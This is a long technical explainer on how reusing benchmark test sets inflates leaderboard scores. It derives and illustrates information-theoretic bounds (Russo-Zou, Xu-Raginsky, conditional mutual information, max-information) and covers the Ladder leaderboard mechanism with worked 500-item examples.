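# Mutual-information bounds and benchmark reuse: how much leaderboard gains can overstate capability

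## How reusing a test set can inflate scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that developers use to measure and compare AI models. A model's score is the share of items it gets right, and a leaderboard lists models by score. Developers usually test a model, change something, test again on the same items and keep the version that scores best, and many other developers do the same with those items. The top model's score can then be higher than it would be on fresh items of the same kind. Two results from information theory, one by Daniel Russo and James Zou and one by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky, set an upper limit on this excess, which can be large only if the chosen model carries a lot of information about the particular items in the test.

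### The test set as a sample

A benchmark of 500 programming tasks is useful because it indicates how well a model would do on other programming tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. A model's population accuracy is the share of that population it would get right, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that share.

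The score is estimated from a sample of items, so it has sampling error. For n independent items and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 500 items, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. So a model with a true accuracy of 80%, developed without any use of the test set, will usually score between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving this spread takes four times as many items.

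Some of the spread comes from which items happened to be in the test, and some from the model, which can answer the same question differently on two runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. The 1.8 points include both, provided the model answers each item once. Running every item several times averages out the prediction noise but not the data noise.

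The formula also assumes that items are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of them. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP was three times what the simple formula gave.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a test has one item, and two models each have a 50% chance of getting any item right. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, and at least one model is right in three of them. The better of the two scores therefore averages 75%, although both models have a population accuracy of 50%. The extra 25 percentage points come from reporting the higher score after seeing the results, since neither model learned anything about the item.

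The effect is smaller on a longer test, but it does not disappear. If five models all have 80% population accuracy and make their mistakes independently, the best score on a 500-item test averages about 82.1%. On 500 fresh items, the winner would average 80%. Real models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the effect because their scores rise and fall together.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this "winner's curse" on current leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the items and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, the two entries tied for first among 173 scored 79.2%, which was an estimated 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 items. Keeping the items private does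 not reduce this overstatement, because it comes from sampling noise. The method treats the pool of models as fixed, so it does not account for developers who build models in response to the leaderboard.

### When later models build on earlier results

Adaptive reuse means designing or choosing later models based on earlier results on the same test set. This breaks the usual statistical guarantee.

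Suppose first that developers fix k models before anyone looks at a test set of n items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the k scores differs from its population accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). On 500 items, at 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 6.1 points for one model and 9.1 points for a hundred. These margins are wider than the standard error suggests because the inequality holds whatever the true accuracies are. Testing a hundred models instead of one adds only three points because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm.

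Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on running reliable leaderboards, point out that this argument fails once each submission may depend on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality takes the model as fixed and the items as random. If results on those items shaped the model, then the model depends partly on which items happened to be drawn, and the usual confidence interval no longer applies to its score.

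*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example of how a fairly natural way to build a classifier can inflate scores. Each item has a yes/no label and many yes/no features, all set by coin flips, so no rule can beat 50% on fresh items. An analyst checks how well each feature predicts the label in the sample, keeps those that do better than 50%, and combines them by vote. On the same sample, the resulting rule scores 55% if the analyst has asked a tenth as many questions as there are items, and 67% if the analyst has asked as many questions as items. Smith explains that, with k questions and n items, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) under adaptive reuse, compared with √((log k)/n) when the analyst fixes all the questions beforehand.

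A model's adaptivity gap is the part of its excess score that arises because someone chose or built the model using results on the same test items. Because developers can adapt to the scores alone, the gap can arise even if no test item ever reaches a developer or a training set, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

### Information about the sample

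Smith also gives a contrived example with only two questions. The analyst picks the first question so that the trailing digits of its answer encode the entire data set. The second question can then fit that data set perfectly and be nearly worthless on the population. The number of questions can therefore be a poor guide to the danger, since these two answers do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones would because they reveal so much.

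Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a true/false item is equally likely to have either answer, a developer who learns the answer gains 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the same quantity measured with natural logarithms). A tip that is right three times out of four gives about 0.19 bits, and a tip that is right half the time gives none. For a leaderboard, the two quantities are the test sample and the top-ranked model.

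The bounds also need a limit on how noisy the scores are to begin with. A random quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. An item graded right or wrong scores either 1 or 0, so its σ is at most 1/2. The average over 500 independent such items has a σ of at most 0.5/√500, or about 2.2 points. This is slightly more than the 1.8 points above because it covers the worst case, a model that gets half the items right.

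### Other reasons a score can overstate capability

The inflation described so far comes from selecting on sampling noise, either by picking the luckiest of several finished models or by building new models on lucky results. The mutual-information bounds were designed for this problem. A score can also mislead because of contamination, distribution shift, or a test that measures the wrong thing, and a small bound does not rule these out.

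Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is a particular worry with language models, which learn from huge collections of web text that nobody has fully checked. Mutual-information bounds still hold for a contaminated model, but they have to include the information about the test sample that came through the training data. A bound that counts only what the leaderboard revealed will be much too small.

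Distribution shift means that the old test items and the new ones used to check them differ in kind or difficulty. This matters most when interpreting the evidence, because a drop from 80% on the old test to 70% on a new one could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new items are harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split such a drop into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and sampling error, and attributed most of the drop they found on new images to the distribution gap. They add that it is unclear how to tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model.

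Finally, a test can accurately measure something other than the ability we care about. A model's score on multiple-choice medical questions might match its population accuracy on such questions, yet the model might still be bad at taking a history from a confused patient. This is a problem of construct validity, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses at length for machine learning. New questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same flaw.

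### Levels and gains

Leaderboard announcements mostly report gains over the previous record, and a gain can be more accurate than either of the two scores behind it. Suppose the old leader scored 78% with a population accuracy of 76%, and the new one scores 80% with a population accuracy of 77.5%. The old score is 2 points too high and the new one is 2.5 points too high. But the reported gain is 2 points and the true gain is 1.5, so the gain is only half a point too high, because the old score's inflation offsets most of the new score's.

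When two models are compared, how much of the inflation in their scores cancels depends on whether they were tuned on the test set to a similar degree. If the old leader is a baseline run once and the new one is the best of 200 variants, nearly all of the inflation appears in the measured gain. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice, and suggests that researchers accept it because they assume that comparing one test-tuned model with another is reasonable.

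Sampling noise also partly cancels when two models take the same test, because an unusually easy or hard set of items tends to shift both scores in the same direction. For two models near 80% on 500 items, the difference in scores would have a standard error of 2.5 points if each model had its own separate test. If they share a test and their results have a correlation of one half, Miller's formula gives 1.8 points, the same as the standard error of a single score. Real results seem to be close to this. Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that the noise in a difference is typically about as large as the noise in a single score.

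That still makes small gains in the top score hard to confirm. Xu and colleagues counted 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points. They found that 7 of the 13 were smaller than the 0.9 points by which the leaders' scores in their snapshot were overstated. This comparison is a bit harsh because it compares a difference between two scores with the inflation in one, and the previous leader's score was probably inflated by luck too, which would offset some of the inflation in the gain. But 0.8 points is less than half the standard error of a typical difference on 500 items, so the benchmark can't show whether the seven gains were real.

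### The puzzle

By the theory above, reuse could have made some of the most popular benchmarks useless long ago. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, has a test set of 10,000 items and appears in more than 15,000 papers, each with an unknown number of evaluations. With k = 15,000 and n = 10,000, √(k/n) is above 1, ignoring constant factors. An error of 1 is 100 percentage points, so in the worst case the scores could be meaningless. If researchers had fixed all those models in advance, the error bound would have been √((log k)/n), or about 3 points.

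Yet benchmarks seem to have worked. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers published them online. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the measured accuracies. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, a much bigger image benchmark, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Results on new ImageNet test items and a survey of over a hundred Kaggle competitions have also been reassuring about overfitting.

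Stable rankings are limited evidence that scores are accurate, because the order would still be correct if every model on a leaderboard scored three points too high. Hardt also does not extend the reassurance about rankings to today's language models. Their developers train on different and mostly unknown data, which skews comparisons. In benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the top ones, but this results from how the ranking combines tasks and would happen even without overfitting.

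The gap between theory and experience has several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt showed that a leaderboard can stay accurate if it releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. One explanation is that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements may unintentionally be doing something similar. Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has many criteria, and so many ways of being best.

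More generally, ordinary developers may learn very little about the test sample from each score. The √(k/n) rate describes an analyst who makes systematic use of every answer. A research group that looks at one score and then spends three months on a new architecture doesn't use scores this way, but its submission still adds one to k. Unlike a bound that depends only on the number of submissions, a bound that depends on mutual information falls when developers learn less from each score.

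## The Russo-Zou and Xu-Raginsky bounds, step by step

Russo and Zou proved the first bound in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2016), and Xu and Raginsky extended it in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). Both bounds limit the average difference between the chosen model's score and its population accuracy, and both grow with the square root of a mutual information. They differ in which mutual information they use and in what they assume about the items.

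### The two theorems

Russo and Zou consider an analyst who could compute any of m statistics from a data set, and who decides which one to report after looking at the data. On a leaderboard, the statistics are the scores of m candidate models on the same test. Let φᵢ be the score of model i and μᵢ its population accuracy. Let φ without a subscript be the whole list of scores, and T the number of the model that the developers choose. Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that if every φᵢ − μᵢ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

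|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2·I(T;φ)).

E averages over all the test samples the benchmark's makers could have drawn, and over any randomness in the choice. T can depend on the scores in any way, including through many rounds of testing and revising. The candidates have to include every model the developers might have ended up with on a different draw of items, so m can be extremely large. But m does not appear in the bound, which depends only on how much the choice reveals about the scores.

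Xu and Raginsky start from the sample itself. Let S be a sample of n items, drawn independently from the same distribution, and let W be the model that comes out at the end. In their paper S is a training set and W is what an algorithm learns from it, but the mathematics is the same if S is a test set and W is the model that developers arrive at after using it. Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the result on a single item is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every possible model, then

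|average gap| ≤ √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n).

This formula uses the σ of a single item, while Russo and Zou's uses the σ of the whole score. With n independent items, the score's σ is the item's σ divided by √n, so the two right-hand sides differ only in their information terms.

For items marked right or wrong, σ is at most 1/2, so 2σ² is at most 1/2 and both bounds reduce to

average gap ≤ √(I/(2n)), with I in nats.

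By the same formula, an average gap of G requires at least 2nG² nats of information. A gap of 5 points requires at least 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) on 500 items and 50 nats (72 bits) on 10,000 items.

For a model with an accuracy p other than 50%, Russo and Zou quote a sharper formula, σ² = (1−2p)/(2·ln((1−p)/p)). This gives a σ of 0.465 at 80% accuracy and 0.391 at 95%, which lowers the bound by 7% and 22%. These reductions are modest and hold only if the models likely to be chosen are that accurate.

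### Which information counts

Russo and Zou's information term, I(T;φ), is never larger than Xu and Raginsky's, I(S;W). The scores are calculated from the sample, so any information the chosen model contains about the scores is also information about the sample. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. The two terms are equal if the choice depends on the sample only through the candidates' scores.

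The choice of which result to report can reveal much more about the data as a whole than about the averages being compared. Russo and Zou give the example of a biologist who measures many markers in a group of patients, picks the marker that varies most between patients, and reports its average. This choice may reveal a great deal about the data. But if the measurements are normally distributed, a sample's variance is independent of its average, so the choice reveals nothing about the averages. I(T;φ) is then zero, and the reported average has no bias. A bound based on everything the choice reveals about the data would still be positive.

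Xu and Raginsky accept this possible looseness because I(S;W) is often much easier to calculate. Their version also allows infinitely many possible models, while Russo and Zou assume a finite list.

### The proof

Let g(s,w) be the score of model w on sample s minus the model's population accuracy. The proof bounds G, the average of g(S,W). It compares the real pair (S,W) with an imaginary pair (S′,W′), where W′ has the same distribution as W but S′ is a fresh sample that was not used to choose W′. Let P be the distribution of (S,W) and Q the distribution of (S′,W′).

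1. By definition, mutual information is the relative entropy between these two distributions, a measure of how far P is from Q: I(S;W) = D(P‖Q), the average of ln(P/Q) under P.

2. The Donsker-Varadhan formula gives a lower limit on relative entropy. For any function F for which the terms are finite, D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[e^F]. To see why, multiply Q by e^F and rescale it to get a new distribution R. The right-hand side then equals D(P‖Q) − D(P‖R), and a relative entropy is never negative.

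3. Choose F = λg, where λ is any number. This gives I(S;W) ≥ λG − ln E_Q[e^(λg)].

4. For any fixed model, g has mean zero on a fresh sample. With n independent items it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n, which means, by the exact definition, that the average of e^(λg) is at most e^(λ²σ²/(2n)). Since this is true of every model, it is also true of a randomly drawn one. So I(S;W) ≥ λG − λ²σ²/(2n).

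5. This holds for every λ. The right-hand side is largest at λ = nG/σ², where it equals nG²/(2σ²).

6. So I(S;W) ≥ nG²/(2σ²), and solving for G gives |G| ≤ √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n).

The same steps prove Russo and Zou's bound if we replace the sample S with the list of scores φ, and σ/√n with the σ of a whole score.

In their proof, Xu and Raginsky apply the formula to the raw result instead of the difference from population accuracy. Step 4 then fails if the candidates differ in accuracy. For example, if a model with 10% accuracy and one with 90% are chosen equally often, the score of a randomly drawn model on a fresh sample will be about 40 points above or below the mean of 50%, however many items the test has. Subtracting the population accuracy first, as above, repairs the step and leaves the theorem unchanged.

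### When the bound is tight

At one extreme, developers choose a model without using the test set, so the mutual information and the average gap are both zero. The same is true if they split the items into two independent halves, choose the model with one and report its score on the other.

At the other extreme, m equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed scores, and the developers pick the highest. Each candidate is equally likely to win, so the choice carries ln m nats of information and the bound is σ√(2·ln m). The actual average inflation slowly approaches this bound as m grows. With two candidates, the inflation is 0.56σ and the bound is 1.18σ. With 100 candidates, they are 2.51σ and 3.03σ, and with a million, 4.86σ and 5.26σ.

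Between these extremes, the inflation depends on how close the candidates are in quality. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, of which 999 were equally good and one was better by between one and four standard deviations. As the best candidate's lead grew, the bias of the winning score fell, and so did the bound. If one model is far ahead, it would rank first on nearly every test sample, so knowing that it won gives almost no information about the particular items. A bound based only on the number of candidates would not fall as the lead grew.

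Reporting the average score of several leaders also reduces the inflation. Russo and Zou show that, for equally good candidates, the average score of the top m₀ out of m is inflated by at most σ√(2·ln(m/m₀)). For the top ten of 100 models the bound is 2.15σ, compared with 3.03σ for the winner alone.

The bound can be nearly exact for right-or-wrong items too. Suppose the answers to a yes/no test are fair coin flips, and developers get a separate tip about each answer that is right three times out of four. A model that follows the tips will average 75% on this test but only 50% on a fresh set of flips, so the gap is 25 points. Each tip carries 0.13 nats, and n tips carry n times as much, so n cancels and the bound is √(0.13/2), or about 25.6 points. If the tips are right only 55% of the time, the gap and the bound are both 5.0 points. If developers learn every answer, the gap is 50 points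 and the bound is 59.

### Why it is a cap and not an estimate

In that example, the developers used everything they learned to raise the score, but a choice can also carry information that doesn't raise it. Take the earlier case of two coin-flipping models and a one-item test. If the developers break ties at random, their choice carries 0.35 nats and the bound is 42 points. If they always break ties in favour of the first model, it carries 0.56 nats and the bound rises to 53 points. The actual inflation is 25 points either way.

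Russo and Zou describe a more extreme case, in which the value of the first statistic decides which of the others the analyst reports. On a leaderboard, the developers would release model 2 if model 1's score falls in the lowest range, model 3 if it falls in the next range, and so on. The choice carries about ln m nats of information, as much as picking the best of m equal models. But if the models' scores are independent, the released model's score is not inflated. The bound is loose here because I(T;φ) includes what the choice reveals about every model's score, and only what it reveals about the released model's own score can cause bias.

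Therefore, no lower bound based on information alone can hold for every way of choosing, but Russo and Zou proved one for picking the top score. Suppose the scores are independent normal variables with variance 1 and any means. Then the average squared error of the winning score is at least H(T)/8 − 2.5 and at most 10·H(T) + 1.5, where H(T) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable the winner is. H(T) equals the mutual information when the scores alone determine the choice, so under this rule a choice with very high information has a large error. The constants are too loose for practical use because the lower bound is negative until H(T) reaches about 20 nats, which would take hundreds of millions of candidates.

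They obtained sharper results for a rule that picks at random among the candidates scoring above a high threshold, or picks a fixed default if there are none. Under this rule, the average squared error is at least H(T) for normal scores with variance 1, even if they are correlated. For scores with the heavier tails of an exponential distribution, the bias itself is at least H(T)/2.

### Where independence comes in

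The √n in Xu and Raginsky's theorem comes from averaging n independent items. Russo and Zou's proposition requires only that each candidate's score be sub-Gaussian with a known σ. Russo and Zou note that it therefore applies to structured data such as time series and networks, where items may not be independent.

Dependence between items still matters because it makes σ larger. Suppose a 500-item test consists of 100 groups of five, and a model always gets either all five items in a group right or all five wrong. The score is then an average of 100 independent results. Its σ is 0.5/√100, or 5 points, instead of the 2.2 points that 500 independent items would give, so the bound is 2.2 times as large. Real groups are less extreme, but on DROP, where Miller's standard error tripled, a bound based on the raw number of questions would be about three times too small. The same problem may affect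 SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from only a few repositories.

Whether the items are identically distributed matters less. Many benchmarks have fixed quotas, such as 100 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions, so their items do not all come from one distribution. If the items are independent, the σ of the score is still at most 0.5/√n. In this example, the population accuracy in the bound is the model's accuracy on an equal mix of algebra and geometry questions.

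### Average gaps and individual gaps

Both theorems bound the average error in a score over all the test samples that might have been drawn. But a benchmark is a single sample, and its users want to know how far off its scores could be. The average error can be small even if some samples give large errors, because those errors are rare or because errors in opposite directions cancel.

The first problem is easy to fix. Xu and Raginsky show that the average absolute gap is at most √(2σ²(I + ln 2)/n). For a choice among 100 models on 10,000 items, this is 1.6 points. Russo and Zou's earlier bound on the same quantity multiplies the information term by a constant of up to 36, which gives 55 points here.

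Rare errors are harder to rule out. Theorem 3 in Xu and Raginsky's paper gives a number of items that is enough to keep the gap below α with probability at least 1 − β:

n = (8σ²/α²)·(I/β + ln(2/β)).

A choice among 100 fixed models carries at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats of information. If we want a gap below 5 points with 95% probability, α and β are both 0.05, and the formula gives 800 × (92.1 + 3.7), or about 76,600 items.

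If developers fix the 100 models before anyone sees the test, a union bound, which adds up the models' separate chances of a large error, needs far fewer test items. The earlier Hoeffding formula, 2k·exp(−2ε²n), falls to 5% at n = 200 × ln(4,000), or about 1,660 items. The guarantee covers all 100 models at once, so it also covers whichever one the developers pick. Keeping only the average gap below 5 points takes just 921 items under the bound √(I/(2n)).

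Theorem 3 needs so many items mainly because it divides the information by the failure probability. Xu and Raginsky's argument, adapted from earlier work by Bassily and colleagues, uses 20 hypothetical test samples, each with its own developers who choose a model in the same way, and a monitor who knows the population accuracies and picks the largest of the 20 gaps. If each gap had more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5 points, the largest would exceed 5 points more than half the time, so its average would be above 2.5 points. But the 20 choices together carry at most 20 times the information of one, plus ln 40 nats for the monitor's pick. With 76,634 items or more, the bound on averages therefore limits the largest gap to an average of 2.5 points, so the chance for each gap can't be more than 5%.

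### Rare large errors and max-information

A better proof could reduce the 76,600, but no proof that uses only the mutual information could get down to the union bound. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If a bad event has probability δ when the choice is independent of the sample, its probability can be as high as k/(2·log₂(1/δ)) when the choice and the sample share k bits of mutual information. A choice among 100 models carries up to 6.6 bits. If an independently chosen model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a gap above 5 points, 6.6 bits allow a 30% chance for the chosen model, while the union bound limits it to 5%.

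This happens because mutual information is an average. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no items with coin-flip answers. With 99% probability the developers submit a model they built without the test, and with 1% probability they submit one that contains all 500 answers. The average information is 1% of 500 bits, or 5 bits. A choice among 32 equally likely models also carries 5 bits. But the best of 32 ordinary models is very unlikely to score 20 points too high on this test, whereas the memorising model scores 50 points too high every time they submit it.

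As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed max-information, which is based on the most revealing outcome instead of the average one. The max-information between S and W is at most k bits if learning W never makes any particular sample more than 2^k times as likely. An approximate version ignores outcomes with a total probability of β. If the approximate max-information is k bits, then any bad event that has probability δ when W is chosen independently of S has probability at most 2^k·δ + β under the actual choice. In the memorising example, setting β to 1% removes the memorised model and leaves a max-information of zero. The chance of a large gap is then at most its value under an independent choice plus 1%, which describes the example accurately.

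Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) proved in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that m bits of mutual information also limit the approximate max-information to k bits with β = (m + 0.54)/k, for any positive k. For the choice among 100 models, combining this result at k = 145 with Hoeffding's inequality reduces the required number of items from about 76,600 to about 21,800. That is still 13 times what the union bound requires, because k must be large to keep β below 5%.

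Max-information has its own disadvantage, which Russo and Zou point out. Suppose that one of 1,000 models is so far ahead that it wins on 99.9% of test samples, and the others share the remaining 0.1% equally. The mutual information is only about 0.015 nats, but the max-information is 13.8 nats, because any particular one of the others has only about a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its win would reveal a lot about the sample. As the leader improves further, the bias falls but the max-information rises. The approximate version avoids this only if β is large enough to exclude these rare wins.

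*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) describes another family of high-probability guarantees, called PAC-Bayesian bounds. These compare the probabilities with which a procedure picks each model after seeing the data with reference probabilities fixed beforehand. In the stronger bounds, the failure probability enters only through its logarithm, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% loosens the bound only slightly. For a leaderboard, somebody would have to choose the reference probabilities without using the test results, which is difficult if later models build on earlier scores.

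### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information also counts details of the test items that have almost no effect on the score. Suppose a model contains one long test question word for word, and specifying this question takes 1,000 bits. On a 500-item test, those bits alone make √(I/(2n)) equal 83 points, although knowing one item can raise the score by at most 0.2 points. If the data include exact real numbers, a single data point can carry infinite information. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, note that the mutual information can be infinite even for a rule that only checks whether a number is above a cut-off, although such rules hardly overfit.

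Their alternative measures whether someone could recognise the test items, given the model and a list of possibilities. It works as follows.

1. Draw 2n items from the population and arrange them in n pairs.
2. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which item goes into the test. The other item is a "ghost" that nobody uses.
3. Let the developers choose a model with the help of the n test items.
4. Show an observer all 2n items and the chosen model, but not the coin flips. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is how much the model tells this observer about the flips.

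The CMI is at most n bits, or n·ln 2 nats, because there are n coin flips. The observer already has the full text of every item, so a model that contains one test question reveals only which item of its pair was in the test, which is 1 bit however long the question is.

For scores between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|average gap| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

For the model with the memorised question, this gives 5.3 points instead of 83. The CMI is never larger than I(S;W), because the model depends on the pairs and the coin flips only through the test sample they produce. But for equal amounts of information, √(2·CMI/n) is twice √(I/(2n)), so the CMI bound is an improvement only if the CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W). For a choice among 100 fixed models, both quantities are at most ln 100 nats, and using that limit in the CMI formula would double the bound.

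They also prove a bound that is useful for nearly perfect scores. The average population error rate is at most twice the average test error rate, plus 3·CMI/n. If the best of 100 fixed models always gets a perfect score on 1,000 items, its average population error rate is at most 1.4%, whereas the ordinary formula gives a limit of 4.8%. The ordinary formula gives the lower limit once the average test error rate is above about 3.4%.

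The bound can be refined by measuring the information a model carries about each item separately. A score is an average over items, so the average gap depends only on how the chosen model is related to each individual item. Suppose the answers are coin flips, and the model depends on the test only through whether the number of "yes" answers is even. The model then carries one bit about the whole sample but nothing about any single item, so its score is not inflated. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Bu and colleagues with showing that information about individual items gives a better bound on the average gap. They also describe a learning algorithm for which most existing information bounds fail, although older methods can show that it does not overfit.

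Like ordinary mutual information, CMI is an average, so it cannot rule out rare large errors. It also doesn't add up simply when each analysis depends on earlier results, which Steinke and Zakynthinou acknowledge and which limits its use for leaderboards. They propose a stricter variant that does add up, based on the worst possible set of paired items and distribution of coin flips. Ordinary mutual information needs no such change, because the information from successive submissions can be added even if each submission builds on the last.

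## Picking the best of many submissions: a 500-item example and Chatbot Arena

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, each marked right or wrong, and its leaderboard receives 100 submissions from many developers. The organisers keep the items private, so developers learn about them only from the leaderboard. With n = 500, the bound √(I/(2n)) becomes √(I/1000), with I in nats. The cap on the winner's average gap therefore depends only on how much information about the test sample reaches the developers, which varies enormously with what the leaderboard publishes.

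### Adding up what a leaderboard reveals

Russo and Zou model repeated testing as a series of rounds. In round i, the developers choose a model Tᵢ in the light of everything published so far, and the leaderboard returns a result Yᵢ, which may be the exact score, a rounded score or something vaguer. The transcript H is the list of all models and results so far. After k rounds, the developers settle on a final model T. The paper's composition lemma states that

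I(T;φ) ≤ I(H_k;φ) = the sum, over rounds i = 1 to k, of I(Yᵢ; φ(Tᵢ) | Hᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ).

Here φ is again the list of every candidate's score, φ(Tᵢ) is the score of the model submitted in round i, and the vertical bar means "given what the developers already know".

The inequality is the data-processing inequality again. Developers can't get more information about the test sample from the transcript than it contains, however long they study it. The equality comes from the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information in a transcript is the sum of what each result adds to the earlier ones. Choosing the next model adds nothing to the sum, because that choice depends only on earlier results and on ideas from outside the test. If the leaderboard reports exact scores, repeating a submission also adds nothing, because the developers already know the score.

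Russo and Zou suggest treating the sum as a budget. Organisers decide how large a gap they can tolerate, work out how many nats that allows, and stop testing when the results have used them up.

The lemma assumes that developers learn about the test items only through the leaderboard. If they have their own copies of the items, as with many public benchmarks, the transcript must also include every private test run, and usually nobody knows how many there were.

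Calculating the terms exactly would require knowing how likely each result was, but a result with r possible values carries at most ln r nats of information, and a transcript with R possible versions carries at most ln R.

### Three ways of running the same leaderboard

Suppose first that developers fix all 100 models beforehand, and the leaderboard shows only which one is best at the end. The winner's identity then carries at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of information, so the cap is √(4.6/1000), or 6.8 points.

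Now suppose the leaderboard publishes every exact score, and developers can respond to each one. A score on 500 items can take 501 values, from 0 to 500 correct, so it carries up to ln 501, or 6.2 nats. A hundred scores carry up to 622 nats, and the cap is 79 points. At 161 submissions the cap passes 100 points and becomes useless, since no score can be more than 100 points too high.

The limit of 622 nats is generous because it is calculated as if a score of 3% were as likely as 80%. A fixed model with 80% accuracy nearly always gets between 375 and 425 items right, so its score carries only about 3.6 nats. The scores of a hundred such models would carry at most 361 nats, which lowers the cap to 60 points. Rounding the published scores to whole percentage points lowers the general cap only from 79 points to 68, even though it reduces the number of possible values from 501 to 101.

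Some of this danger is real, because the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) when developers exploit every exact score. A bound that counts possible transcripts has to allow for developers who do this, although most don't.

A third leaderboard shows only which submissions set new records. Suppose that at most ten of the 100 submissions do. The first always sets one, so a transcript only has to identify up to nine others among the remaining 99. There are about 1.9 trillion possible transcripts. The natural logarithm of that number is 28, so the transcript carries at most 28 nats, and the cap is 17 points.

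| What the leaderboard publishes | Possible transcripts | Information, at most | Cap on the average gap | 95% limit on a single gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 fixed models did best | 100 | 4.6 nats | 6.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Which submissions set records (at most ten) | 1.9 trillion | 28 nats | 17 points | 18 points |
| All 100 exact scores | about 10²⁷⁰ | 622 nats | 79 points | 79 points |

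The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Once developers have settled how they will respond to results, each possible transcript leads to one final model, so they could in principle list all these models before the test begins. Adaptive testing then becomes a choice from a very long fixed list, and the ordinary formula 2k·exp(−2ε²n) applies, with k as the number of transcripts. Limiting the number of transcripts therefore avoids the large penalty in Xu and Raginsky's high-probability guarantee.

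### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt used this kind of counting to justify the Ladder, a rule for publishing record scores. The organisers set a margin η, and the leaderboard processes each submission as follows.

1. Compare its score with the best score published so far.
2. If it is higher by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

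Developers whose submission falls short learn only that it fell short, not by how much, so they can't use small fluctuations in the score to guide their next attempt.

The counting argument relies on the fact that scores cannot exceed 100%. With a margin of three points, for example, there is room for only about ten records between 70% and 100%, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard repeats the same score between records, so anyone could reconstruct the whole transcript from the positions and values of the records. Blum and Hardt show that for k submissions this takes at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η) bits, which grows only logarithmically with k.

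In the 500-item example, the 28 nats cover which submissions set records but not their scores. If the leaderboard also publishes the ten record scores in whole percentage points, each higher than the last, those scores add at most 31 nats and raise the cap from 17 points to 24. If it publishes no scores and there are still at most ten records, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the cap from 17 points to 26. With exact scores, the bound would stop being useful long before 10,000 submissions.

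Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. They also show that no method can do better than order √((log k)/n), even if developers fix all their models in advance. The guarantee mainly describes how the error grows with the number of submissions. For 500 items and 100 submissions, the upper bound on the error is more than 40 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin, partly because the theorem allows for a score that climbs from zero.

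The Ladder achieves this growth rate by estimating less than an ordinary leaderboard does. It is designed to keep the best published score close to the population accuracy of the best submission so far, and it gives no estimate for the rest. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no practical method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. This limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it leaves most of them unanswered. Organisers who want a full table can run one Ladder for each team or one for each rank, but each additional Ladder releases more information, and the per-team version fails if teams open extra accounts.

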